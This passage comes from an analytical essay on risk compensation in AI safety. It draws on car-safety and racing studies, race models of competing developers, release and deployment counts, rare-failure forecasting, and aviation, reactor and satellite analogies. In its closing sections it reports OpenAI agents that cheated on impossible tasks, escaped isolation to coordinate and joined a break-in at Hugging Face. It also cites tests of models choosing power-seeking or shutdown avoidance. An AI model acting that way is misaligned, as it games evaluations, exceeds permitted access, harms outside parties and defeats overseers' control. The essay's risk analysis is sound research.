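LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, works through an example of this that closely resembles the developer with k = 0. Driving intensity equals the car's safety level times the accident risk, and the driver maximizes intensity times the chance of avoiding an accident. The driver therefore chooses a 50 percent accident risk, whatever the safety level. If the car becomes twice as safe, an engineer who assumes unchanged driving would predict a 25 percent risk, but the driver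 speeds up until it is 50 percent again. The textbook adds that other preferences would give other results, and that theory alone can't determine the size of the offset.

Peltzman's estimate did not hold up well. Robertson (1977) argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman had grouped deaths wrongly and used poor proxies for the causes he meant to measure. After accounting for car and motorcycle involvement and removing the misleading measures, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars and no effect on pedestrian deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations for changes over time, found them unstable, and noted that they disagreed with the comparisons across places on important factors. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety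 regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the devices' direct protection appeared to far outweigh it. On this evidence, the offset for ordinary drivers is probably well short of complete.

It's hard to be more exact, because a safety device changes both what happens in a crash and who crashes. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that seat belts cut the risk of a fatal accident by 45 percent in crash tests, but those tests can't measure whether people take more risks, such as driving in a snowstorm, because a belt makes them feel safe. Police records cover real drivers, but only those who crashed. Cautious people are also more likely to wear belts, so a simple comparison overstates the belt's effect. Maheshri and Winston think that only statistics for whole areas, such as states, can avoid these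 problems, and only for the few questions where a change in policy happens to provide a suitable comparison. In work with Fred Mannering published in 2006, they found that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

Testing an AI safeguard on a fixed model is like crash-testing a car. The test helps to estimate R₁, the risk if nothing else changes, but it doesn't show how the safeguard will affect which model the developer releases next. That effect may also take years to appear. Drivers need time to learn that their cars are safer, and a developer needs time to build the more capable system that a safeguard makes acceptable. Risk is lower in the meantime, so a study that ends too early will underestimate the offset.

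An increase in scale can also cancel a safety gain, even if people drive the same way as before. According to LibreTexts, American traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell by about a third, from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017. Yet because people drove many more miles, the total number of deaths barely changed, from 36,254 in 1994 to 36,650 in 2018. Safer cars may not have caused the extra driving, but even if they did, an offset calculated per mile would not count it.

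### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing is a cleaner test than ordinary traffic because the rules of NASCAR, the main American series, prescribe the safety equipment, the cars are similar and the drivers are all highly skilled (*NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015). Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR race and accident records from 1972 to 1993. Sobel told Insurance Journal that they could in effect watch the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather, respond to changes in the safety of their cars. The drivers became more reckless as the cars became safer. But total injuries still fell, according to the conclusion quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010), so the recklessness offset less than 100 percent of the safety gain.

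Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a later period that included the introduction of the HANS device, a head and neck restraint. *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) gives this as the difference from the earlier study. Comparing races, they found that a major safety rule had led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. The size of an offset can therefore depend on whose risk one counts. Drivers had a new restraint to protect them in the extra accidents, but the rule only increased the danger to spectators. This pattern is worrying for AI because a company can protect itself against lawsuits or leaks more easily than it can protect the public against a catastrophe.

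The most extreme result comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 100 percent among drivers. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying if an accident happened.

The capped model suggests why racing drivers might spend more of a safety gain on speed than commuters do. A commuter saves only a few minutes by driving recklessly, but a racing driver may win by going slightly faster. Fear of a crash therefore keeps the racing driver from pursuing something valuable, and a safer car reduces that fear. If that explanation is right, AI companies are likely to behave more like racing drivers than commuters, since they also care about finishing ahead of each other.

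### When developers compete

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built this rivalry into their safety-performance tradeoff model (2022), which Modeling Cooperation turned into a web application. Each company picks a point on a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so a company can be safer at the same performance. The company can also accept more danger for a better chance of beating its rivals, and in the model this competition can use up the whole safety gain.

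Modeling Cooperation argues that small safety breakthroughs may leave overall safety unchanged, because companies convert them into performance, while large ones can raise it. Safety begins to rise only when making a powerful system safe is so cheap that companies reach a performance boundary, beyond which further gains cost too much. This boundary works like the cap on C, but without the long fall in survival beforehand. In this model, a breakthrough can raise total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation thinks that combination is highly unlikely in practice. Safety research sometimes also helps companies build stronger systems, which can move the boundary and again offset some of the safety gain.

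The model oddly implies that safety research does the most good when companies are not safety-conscious, because they are already going as fast as they can. If companies are fairly careful, a small safety improvement may just lead them to be less careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a working paper dated November, presents a numerical model of a race between three companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize, and reaching the most advanced systems a year earlier multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

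A company in this race will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan's figures give 3 × 0.25 percent plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. A single rule for all three would require only 0.25 percent, because it would count the whole hazard and nobody could gain a lead from speed. The racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would take 69 months and run a risk of about 6 percent.

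Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the companies adjust their speed:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old research share | Research share the companies choose | Resulting risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

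By racing faster, the companies offset between 26 and 34 percent of each safety gain, so most of the gain remains. In the last row, they have reached the most they can spend on capability research, and the offset shrinks, as it does in the capped model. Calculating the offset from the cumulative hazard instead of the probability also gives a smaller figure, between 20 and 27 percent.

This result is much milder than a fixed tolerance would give. In Gan's earlier model, safety gains at the monthly risk ceiling are fully offset, so the monthly risk doesn't fall. The racing companies have no ceiling and instead weigh each month of delay by how much hazard it removes. Better safety research can raise or lower that amount, because each month of research achieves more but there is less danger left to remove. Less productive safety research can therefore also make them go faster. When its productivity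 is three quarters of the baseline, they again spend 95 percent of their computing power on capability research, because a month's delay no longer removes enough hazard to justify the lost lead, and the risk rises to 89.1 percent.

Requiring more safety research has a similar result. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, capability research would take the remaining 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The risk would fall to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the companies used the same share for safety under a common rule on speed.

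These offsets come from a scenario, not from observed companies, so their direction is more credible than their size. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of competition to match. In the scenario, companies also can't cut their own safety spending when outsiders do more. A real company might, which would be another way to lose a safety gain.

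### Do developers have any restraint to relax?

In each of these models, the offset depends on people holding back because of danger. The main objection to applying them to AI is that developers may not be holding back much. If a company already builds the most capable system it can and sells it as widely as it can, it is at the cap. A new safeguard can't lead it to do more, so the public gets the whole safety gain. On this view, the industry may go at full speed until it succeeds or causes a disaster, without risk compensation ever becoming important.

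The objection also applies if developers do show restraint. The most dangerous company would then be the one that underestimated the risk and pressed ahead. Much technical safety research makes that less likely by helping people agree on how dangerous the systems are. Such research improves knowledge of S and C as well as raising S. A test that reveals a model to be more dangerous than its developer thought should make the developer more careful, which adds to the safety gain instead of offsetting it.

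Defenders of the model can accept most of this objection for systems that are neither very capable nor very dangerous. They can answer that it fails for the systems that matter most, because restraint should grow with the stakes. When a system could bring enormous benefits if it works and a catastrophe if it fails, a sensible developer will build far less than it could. That leaves a wide gap between what the developer does and what it would do without fear, and a safety improvement is likely to close part of that gap.

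Some of this restraint appeared in 2026, when OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and Anthropic kept Model 2 unreleased. The OpenAI case also resembles the one-developer model in reverse. When one of its models got into outside systems, OpenAI learned that its safeguards were weaker than it had thought. Its perceived S fell, and it then reduced C.

The pauses are still weak evidence of how developers will respond to an improvement. Anthropic held back a release much more than it held back research. Fear of lawsuits or new regulation can also stop a company for a while, and a better safeguard would not necessarily remove that fear. If a company pauses work until it has a particular safeguard and then resumes, risk rises compared with the pause but may still be lower than if the company had never stopped. Anyone estimating the offset has to specify whether R₀ is the risk during the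 pause or the risk had work never stopped.

Restraint at one company does not remove the pressure on the others. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, provides for safety controls and outside audits but does not limit speed. Gan therefore expects it to lower risk only through better safety work, and expects a faster race to offset part of that benefit.

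## What do more frequent releases do to total risk?

A developer can also spend a safety improvement on releasing more often. This is harder to notice than a riskier model, because no single release looks worse than before. Take again the company that plans 20 releases at 0.5 percent each, for a total risk of 9.5 percent, and suppose that its safety work halves the risk of any given release. It then has four choices:

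| What the company does | Releases | Risk per release | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its plan unchanged | 20 | 0.25% | 4.9% |
| Makes each model more capable | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Releases twice as many models | 40 | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| Makes each model more capable and releases twice as many | 40 | 0.5% | 18.2% |

All four plans respect the limit of 0.5 percent risk per release, but only the unchanged plan keeps the whole safety benefit. If the company makes twice as many releases, each with a 0.25 percent risk, the total risk returns to 9.5 percent, even though each release is half as risky as before. The offset is zero when measured per release and 100 percent when measured on total risk. If the company also makes its models more capable, the total risk nearly doubles, and the offset is about 285 percent.

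The cumulative hazard explains the pattern. When p is small, it is close to Np, where N is the number of decisions and p is the risk of each. If N grows by a factor a and p falls by a factor b, the hazard changes by a factor a/b, so total risk rises only if a is greater than b. Percentage changes can't be compared directly, because a 50 percent cut in the risk of each release offsets a 100 percent increase in releases. A company that releases 30 percent more models every year has to cut the risk of each one by about 23 percent a year to keep its total yearly risk from rising.

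A faster pace raises total risk only if it leads to more releases. If the company needs 20 releases to reach a goal and then stops, making them in five years instead of ten doubles its yearly risk but leaves the total at 9.5 percent. The total grows if the company keeps up the faster pace for the full ten years.

### How often do developers release models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests into one index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

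Most releases never take the lead. Epoch AI also publishes a dated list of models, which runs to August 13, 2026. The table counts the entries from the three companies that have produced every leader so far:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 10 | 17 | 11 |
| Anthropic models | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Google models | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| All three companies | 25 | 37 | 25 |
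| New version numbers | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| New index leaders | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The last column covers about 62 percent of 2026. At the same pace, the three companies would release about 41 models over the full year, compared with 25 in 2024. New leaders have appeared at almost the same rate throughout, so the growth has come from models that didn't take the lead. Some new leaders were also ahead by too little to mean much. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.29 points higher than GPT-5, but the uncertainty range for GPT-5 Pro's score was more than three points wide.

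Many of the 87 entries are updates or variants. Google released three dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 with two smaller versions, mini and nano, and released three versions of GPT-5.6 on one day. The row for version numbers leaves out such repeats, along with the models that OpenAI and Google publish for anyone to download. The count of version numbers has grown faster than the count of models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 almost 15 months after Claude 3 Opus, then released six more Opus models in the next 14 months.

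A developer can train an existing model further and rename it, so a new version number doesn't prove that there was a new training run. Epoch AI records the date of each version separately from the date when the model first appeared, which shows that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o was an update of a model from May. But it gives no figure for the computing power used to train most recent models from the leading companies, and it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Outsiders therefore can't count the new training runs, even though most new dangerous abilities probably come from them.

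The total risk that a fixed limit permits depends heavily on what counts as one release. If a regulator had allowed a risk of 0.5 percent for each of the 37 models of 2025, the permitted total for the year would have been 16.9 percent. If the limit had applied to each of the 13 version numbers, the total would have been 6.3 percent. Both figures assume independent risks, but a small model that shares its design with a larger one on sale the same day may add very little risk. The list can also undercount releases. It omits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in the spring of 2026, and ten other developers have models in the 2026 part of the list.

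Progress sped up as releases became more frequent, so the extra releases matter more than if they had only divided a fixed amount of progress into smaller steps. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Its later analysis found that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The Decoder describes the jumps from one leading model to the next as faster but smaller. They shrank from about six points with o1-mini and o1 in late 2024 to an average of about 1.8 points in 2025, but they stopped shrinking in 2026, when the average was about the same.

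If every point on the index carried the same step risk, the yearly step risk would now be 14/6, or about 2.3, times what it was under the slower trend, however many releases the developers made. But nobody has shown that every point carries the same risk. The index measures performance on tests, and a point gained at today's level could be much more dangerous than one gained in 2023, or less dangerous.

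### Are small, frequent releases safer?

The case for releasing often is that each model differs less from the one before, and the developer learns something from each before releasing the next. Whether smaller steps help depends on how risk grows with the size of a step. Suppose the company makes the same total advance in 40 steps instead of 20, each half as large. If risk is proportional to the size of the step, as in Gan's model, each release carries a 0.25 percent risk and the total is still 9.5 percent.

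If doubling the size of a step quadruples its risk, however, each half-step carries a 0.125 percent risk, and the total falls to 4.9 percent. This could be true if a large jump makes the tests and safeguards built for the previous model inadequate. But every release may carry some risk regardless of its size, because someone could set up a safeguard wrongly or a hurried tester could miss a fault. If half of the original 0.5 percent doesn't depend on step size and the other half is proportional to it, each of the 40 half-steps carries a 0.375 percent risk, and the total rises to 14 percent.

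Both effects can be present at once. Let f be the fixed risk of any release, and let the rest of the risk grow with the square of the step. For N equal steps covering the same total advance, the cumulative hazard is approximately

H = fN + g/N

where g reflects how dangerous it would be to make the whole advance in one jump. More releases raise the first term and lower the second, and the sum is smallest when N = √(g/f). With f = 0.0005 and g = 1.8, 20 releases again carry 0.5 percent each:

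| Releases for the same total advance | Risk per release | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 40 | 0.16% | 6.3% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 120 | 0.06% | 7.2% |
| 240 | 0.05% | 12.0% |

Smaller steps lower the total risk up to 60 releases. Beyond that, the fixed risks add up faster than the jumps become safer. By 240 releases, the total risk is higher than it was at the start, even though each release has about a tenth of the original risk. The best number of releases depends entirely on f and g, which nobody has measured for AI.

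A small gain in general capability can also come with a large gain in a dangerous one. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps and completed none of its ten attacks. Two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed two of its ten attacks and Mythos Preview completed six. On Epoch's index of general capability, GPT-5.5 is less than four points above Opus 4.6.

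Such jumps are to be expected when every step in a long chain has to succeed. If a model succeeds at each of 32 steps 90 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack about 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes 19 percent of attacks, and at 98 percent it completes 52 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that a minor upgrade has a minor risk. Frequent testing helps, because the average number of completed steps gives some warning before the first complete attack. But a developer can test intermediate versions without releasing them, so getting this warning doesn't require frequent releases.

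Releasing a model helps developers learn what tests can't show, such as how people misuse it, and gives others time to prepare. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Disclosed flaws still have to be fixed, but once software makers have fixed one, no later model can use it against an updated system. This is probably the best evidence for releasing in stages, although the stages here gave more people access to one model rather than introducing a series of more capable models.

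Learning can lower the total risk even if the steps are no smaller. If each release teaches the company enough to cut the risk of the next one by 5 percent, starting from 0.5 percent, the total is 6.2 percent over 20 releases and 8.4 percent over 40. Even if the releases never ended, the total would level off at about 9.5 percent. But the total falls only if the company keeps these reductions in risk. If it uses everything it learns to add capability instead, as a fixed tolerance allows, each release still has a 0.5 percent risk and the total over 40 releases is again 18.2 percent.

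Learning from releases also takes time, so if flaws are slow to appear, a company that doubles its pace releases more models without learning more from them. Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 after 42 days, and Opus 5 followed 57 days later. If a flaw takes three months to appear, a company on that schedule will have released one or two more models with the same flaw before it can correct it. Anthropic was late to discover the unintended internet access in its own tests, which shows that problems can stay hidden for a while. It released at least five models between its February and August Risk Reports, although it rated some of them separately.

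Gradual release also does not reduce dangers that arise before release, such as the break-in during OpenAI's internal tests. A company that trains a far more powerful model and uses it internally has already made a large jump in capability, even if it releases the new abilities to the public gradually.

### Aircraft, reactors and satellites

Commercial aviation has also faced a steady risk per flight and a growing number of flights. In 1997, American commercial aviation had 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. This rate fell dramatically between 1950 and 1970 but then stayed flat for two decades, according to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997). The commission warned that the number of accidents would grow with traffic unless the rate fell, and cited Boeing's projection that an airliner would crash somewhere in the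 world almost weekly by 2015. It called for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later quantified the warning for the United States. Commercial aviation averaged six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, and GAO estimated that this could rise to nine by 2007 if flying grew as expected and the accident rate stayed the same. The forecast implies about 50 percent more flying, so cutting the rate by a third would have kept the number at six, and cutting it to a fifth would have brought the number below two.

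Fatal air crashes fell instead of increasing as feared. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported a 65 percent drop over a decade. If the rate fell by that much, GAO's nine accidents would become about three. Safety improved faster than traffic grew, as in the first row of the table of four choices, where the company keeps most or all of its safety gain. Aviation therefore shows that accidents don't have to increase as the number of units grows, but here the regulator and the industry had set out to lower the rate, not just hold it steady.

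In 2003, MIT examined a scenario in which the world's nuclear power capacity would grow from 360 to 1,000 gigawatts by mid-century. The best estimate for American reactors was one accident with core damage in about 10,000 reactor-years. The expansion would involve about 40,000 reactor-years between 2005 and 2055, so four such accidents would be expected at that rate. By the formula for total risk, the chance of at least one is 98 percent.

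The researchers considered four accidents unacceptable and wanted an expected number of one or less, comparable to the safety of the existing fleet. A fourfold reduction in the accident rate would just achieve this, but they recommended a tenfold reduction, to one accident per 100,000 reactor-years. That would lower the expected number to 0.4 and the chance of at least one accident to 33 percent. They derived the acceptable rate from a total, rather than fixing a rate and accepting whatever total followed.

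Their starting figure was doubtful. American reactors had had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in 2,679 reactor-years. At that rate, the same expansion would lead to about 15 accidents instead of four. One accident is too few to establish the true rate, but in a large fleet, a modest underestimate of the rate per reactor means many additional accidents.

The limit on risk from falling satellites comes closest to a fixed tolerance per decision. Since 2001, American guidelines have limited the risk of injuring or killing anyone on the ground to less than 1 in 10,000 for each object that re-enters the atmosphere. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial satellites, applies this limit to each spacecraft. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) points out that this doesn't account for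 cumulative risk. There were almost 5,500 active satellites in the spring of 2022, and GAO's *Large Constellations of Satellites* (2022) cites one estimate that 58,000 more will be launched by 2030.

The FAA expected 0.072 casualties on the ground worldwide in 2021. It expected 0.61 a year by 2035 if twelve planned constellations went ahead and debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry. The chance of at least one casualty in a year would rise from about 7 percent to about 46 percent. Objects exactly at the limit would all comply, but 6,100 of them a year would produce the expected 0.61 casualties.

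SpaceX disputed the second assumption. It asked regulators to correct the analysis (Wattles, *SpaceX fires back at FAA report*) and wrote that Starlink satellites burn up completely (letter quoted in Geo News, 2023). The FAA had allowed for this possibility. Starlink accounted for more than 85 percent of the expected risk in 2035, so without its debris the figure would be at most about 0.09, not far above the 2021 level. The increase therefore depends mainly on one disputed value of p. The record of past reentries can't settle the dispute quickly. SpaceNews cited a count of 358 Starlink satellites that had already come down. Even if none had hurt anyone, that would rule out only risks above about 0.8 percent per satellite, more than 80 times the limit.

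When the FCC asked whether it should also regulate total risk, companies with large constellations preferred the limit per satellite, while other commenters preferred a cumulative assessment. The FAA lists practical problems with a yearly risk budget, such as whether the earliest applicants could use it all up, and whether a satellite should count in the year it is launched or the year it re-enters. These difficulties are real, but the companies launching the most satellites also have an interest in a rule that doesn't limit the combined risk from all of them.

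The comparison with AI is weakest where these industries rely on measured rates. Aviation can divide accidents by departures, but AI has no record of catastrophes from which to calculate p. Low accident rates make learning harder in aviation too. Hank Krakowski, who had co-chaired an industry safety team that grew out of the White House commission, said that too few crashes were left to provide useful data, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that experts had turned to data from safe flights. AI developers can also study near misses, but near misses in today's models may reveal little about how much more capable ones will fail. Even for aviation, *Improving Air Safety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes learning from past accidents as central to safety but predicts that growth will bring threats unlike those of the past.

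The harm also differs. Investigators can use one plane crash to help prevent the next, but nobody would be left to apply the lessons of an existential catastrophe. The FAA could also argue that the individual risk from satellites is a better guide than the collective risk, since any one person's chance of being hit in 2021 was less than 1 in 13 billion. That argument doesn't work for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because each person's risk then equals the total risk.

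A model release is also more like the approval of a new type of aircraft than a flight. The White House commission counted twenty new aircraft models the FAA had certified in ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released the 87 models on Epoch's list in less than 32 months. Many of those were minor variants, but each new AI design still has far less time than a new aircraft to build up a safety record before its successor arrives.

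## What do more deployed systems do to total risk?

A developer can add to total risk without releasing anything new, by running more copies of a model it already has. Each copy is another chance for a rare failure, and with enough copies, a failure too rare to show up in any test can happen every week.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with some independence, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Suppose that each agent does 10 tasks a day and that one task in a million ends in a serious failure. Both of those figures are assumptions. The expected number of failures is then

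30,000 × 10 × 0.000001 = 0.3 a day

or about two a week. A tester who tried 1,000 tasks before launch would have had a 0.1 percent chance of seeing even one failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the tester would need about three million tasks without a failure. The agents get through that many in ten days, and on average they would fail three times along the way. Ordinary use is therefore the first test big enough to find the problem.

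More agents add risk only if they do more work in total. If 60,000 agents did five tasks a day each, the number of failures would stay the same. But a company usually adds agents to get more done, and better safety makes that easier to justify. If the failure rate fell to one in ten million and the company then ran a million agents, together they would fail once a day. That is more than three times as often as before, even though each task would be ten times safer.

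### How many systems are running?

OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users (RTTNews, *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation*, 2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the company's earlier figures as 300 million in December 2024 and over 900 million in February 2026. Weekly users therefore quadrupled in less than two years. If each person used ChatGPT as much as before, the failure rate would have had to fall by three quarters to keep the number of failures steady.

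Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta reported more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that these monthly figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. Adding the figures together would also count many people more than once.

Total risk can keep growing after a release decision. Suppose a company with 900 million users approves a model at a risk of 0.5 percent, and the risk is proportional to use. If the company grows to 1.2 billion users, the model's risk rises to about 0.67 percent without a new release decision.

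Agents that act for people probably matter more than the number of people asking questions. On December 2, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and they are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A dot works on its own virtual computer and can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services. RTTNews reports that it can also sign in to websites with saved passwords and that American Plus subscribers can authorize it to buy things. Users can follow its tasks and stop them. If one in a hundred of OpenAI's paying subscribers ran one dot, that would make the million agents in the example above.

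Programming agents already work on a large scale. By June, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was making 2.6 million public commits (recorded changes to software) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 4.5 percent of all public commits there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The number of failures also depends on whether the failure rate is per decision or per task. Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If these all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made roughly 1,100 decisions a day. One failure per million decisions would mean over 1,000 failures a month, compared with about nine at one failure per million tasks.

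### Forecasting failures that tests miss

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures before launch, using a test set as much as a thousand times smaller than the deployment. Ordinary tests ask the model each question once and record whether the answer was dangerous. If none of 1,000 answers is dangerous, the test doesn't measure how close the model came to giving one that was.

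The new method instead measures how likely each question is to produce a dangerous answer, which the researchers call its elicitation probability. They either ask the question many times and count the dangerous answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model. A question that gets a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, but it would almost certainly look harmless if asked only once.

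Much of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. The method assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where the constants c and k come from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. After a suitable change of scale, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n, and the forecast extends that line.

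Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one in 100 reaches 0.01 percent and one in 1,000 reaches 0.1 percent. (These are invented figures.) While n has grown tenfold, −ln Q has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method expects it to fall by another quarter with every further tenfold increase:

| Questions asked | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
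| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The most effective question in the test worked about one time in 1,000. Among 100,000 questions there is probably one that works about one time in 50. To forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer, the researchers draw a probability for each question and combine them:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

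This is the formula for total risk over a series of releases, with a different p for each question. Jones and colleagues found that the total could be high even when no single question was likely to work.

Their main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a Claude model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 questions meant to draw out instructions for making it. The researchers then made forecasts for four Claude models from sets of 100 to 1,000 questions and checked them against much larger sets. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. The table converts their average errors into factors, so that "20 times" means a forecast typically 20 times too high or too low:

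| What they forecast | Error of the new method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of questions above a set probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from 1,000 test questions | 20 times | 320 times |

The average error in the first row is larger than the error of most forecasts, because a minority of bad misses raise it. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000. The new method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low makes a developer feel safer than it should.

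A second experiment tested whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy themselves elsewhere. The researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and gave the same model multiple-choice questions under them. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases a developer needs to forecast, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one.

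These results show that a clean test of 1,000 questions is weak evidence of safety, but a developer can't use them to tell whether its risk is 0.5 percent or 5 percent. The researchers also assumed that questions in use would resemble those in the test, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail. Models answer billions of questions a day, so forecasting from 1,000 questions would mean extrapolating a millionfold. The researchers expect the trend to continue that far, but they checked it only to about a thousandfold.

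They suggested applying the method to systems already in use, and developers have since begun to publish counts from live monitoring. Anthropic's system blocked about one agent decision in 47,000 in August 2026, or more than 21,000 in the month. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models, and it disclosed six cases, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Neither figure is a failure rate, because a monitor can block harmless actions and nobody can count the harmful ones it lets through.

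### Copies that fail together

The forecasting formula treats answers as independent, but answers from copies of one model aren't, because the copies share the same flaws and often run on the same equipment and handle the same kind of task. In the test of paired agents described earlier, both instances of a model failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. Agents that can communicate may also cause each other to fail.

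METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many accidentally received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

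The failure rate in this incident depends on which agents one counts. The 700 were 58 percent of the agents that exchanged messages, but at most 3.5 percent of all those launched. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent (at least 480) joined in. If every agent had joined independently with a probability of 3.5 percent, about 19 of the 533 would have done so.

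Part of the gap comes from selection, because agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for the board. But the messages also contributed, since hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one had posted a working method. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. METR found that agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The main model involved was unreleased, although OpenAI had launched others as well.

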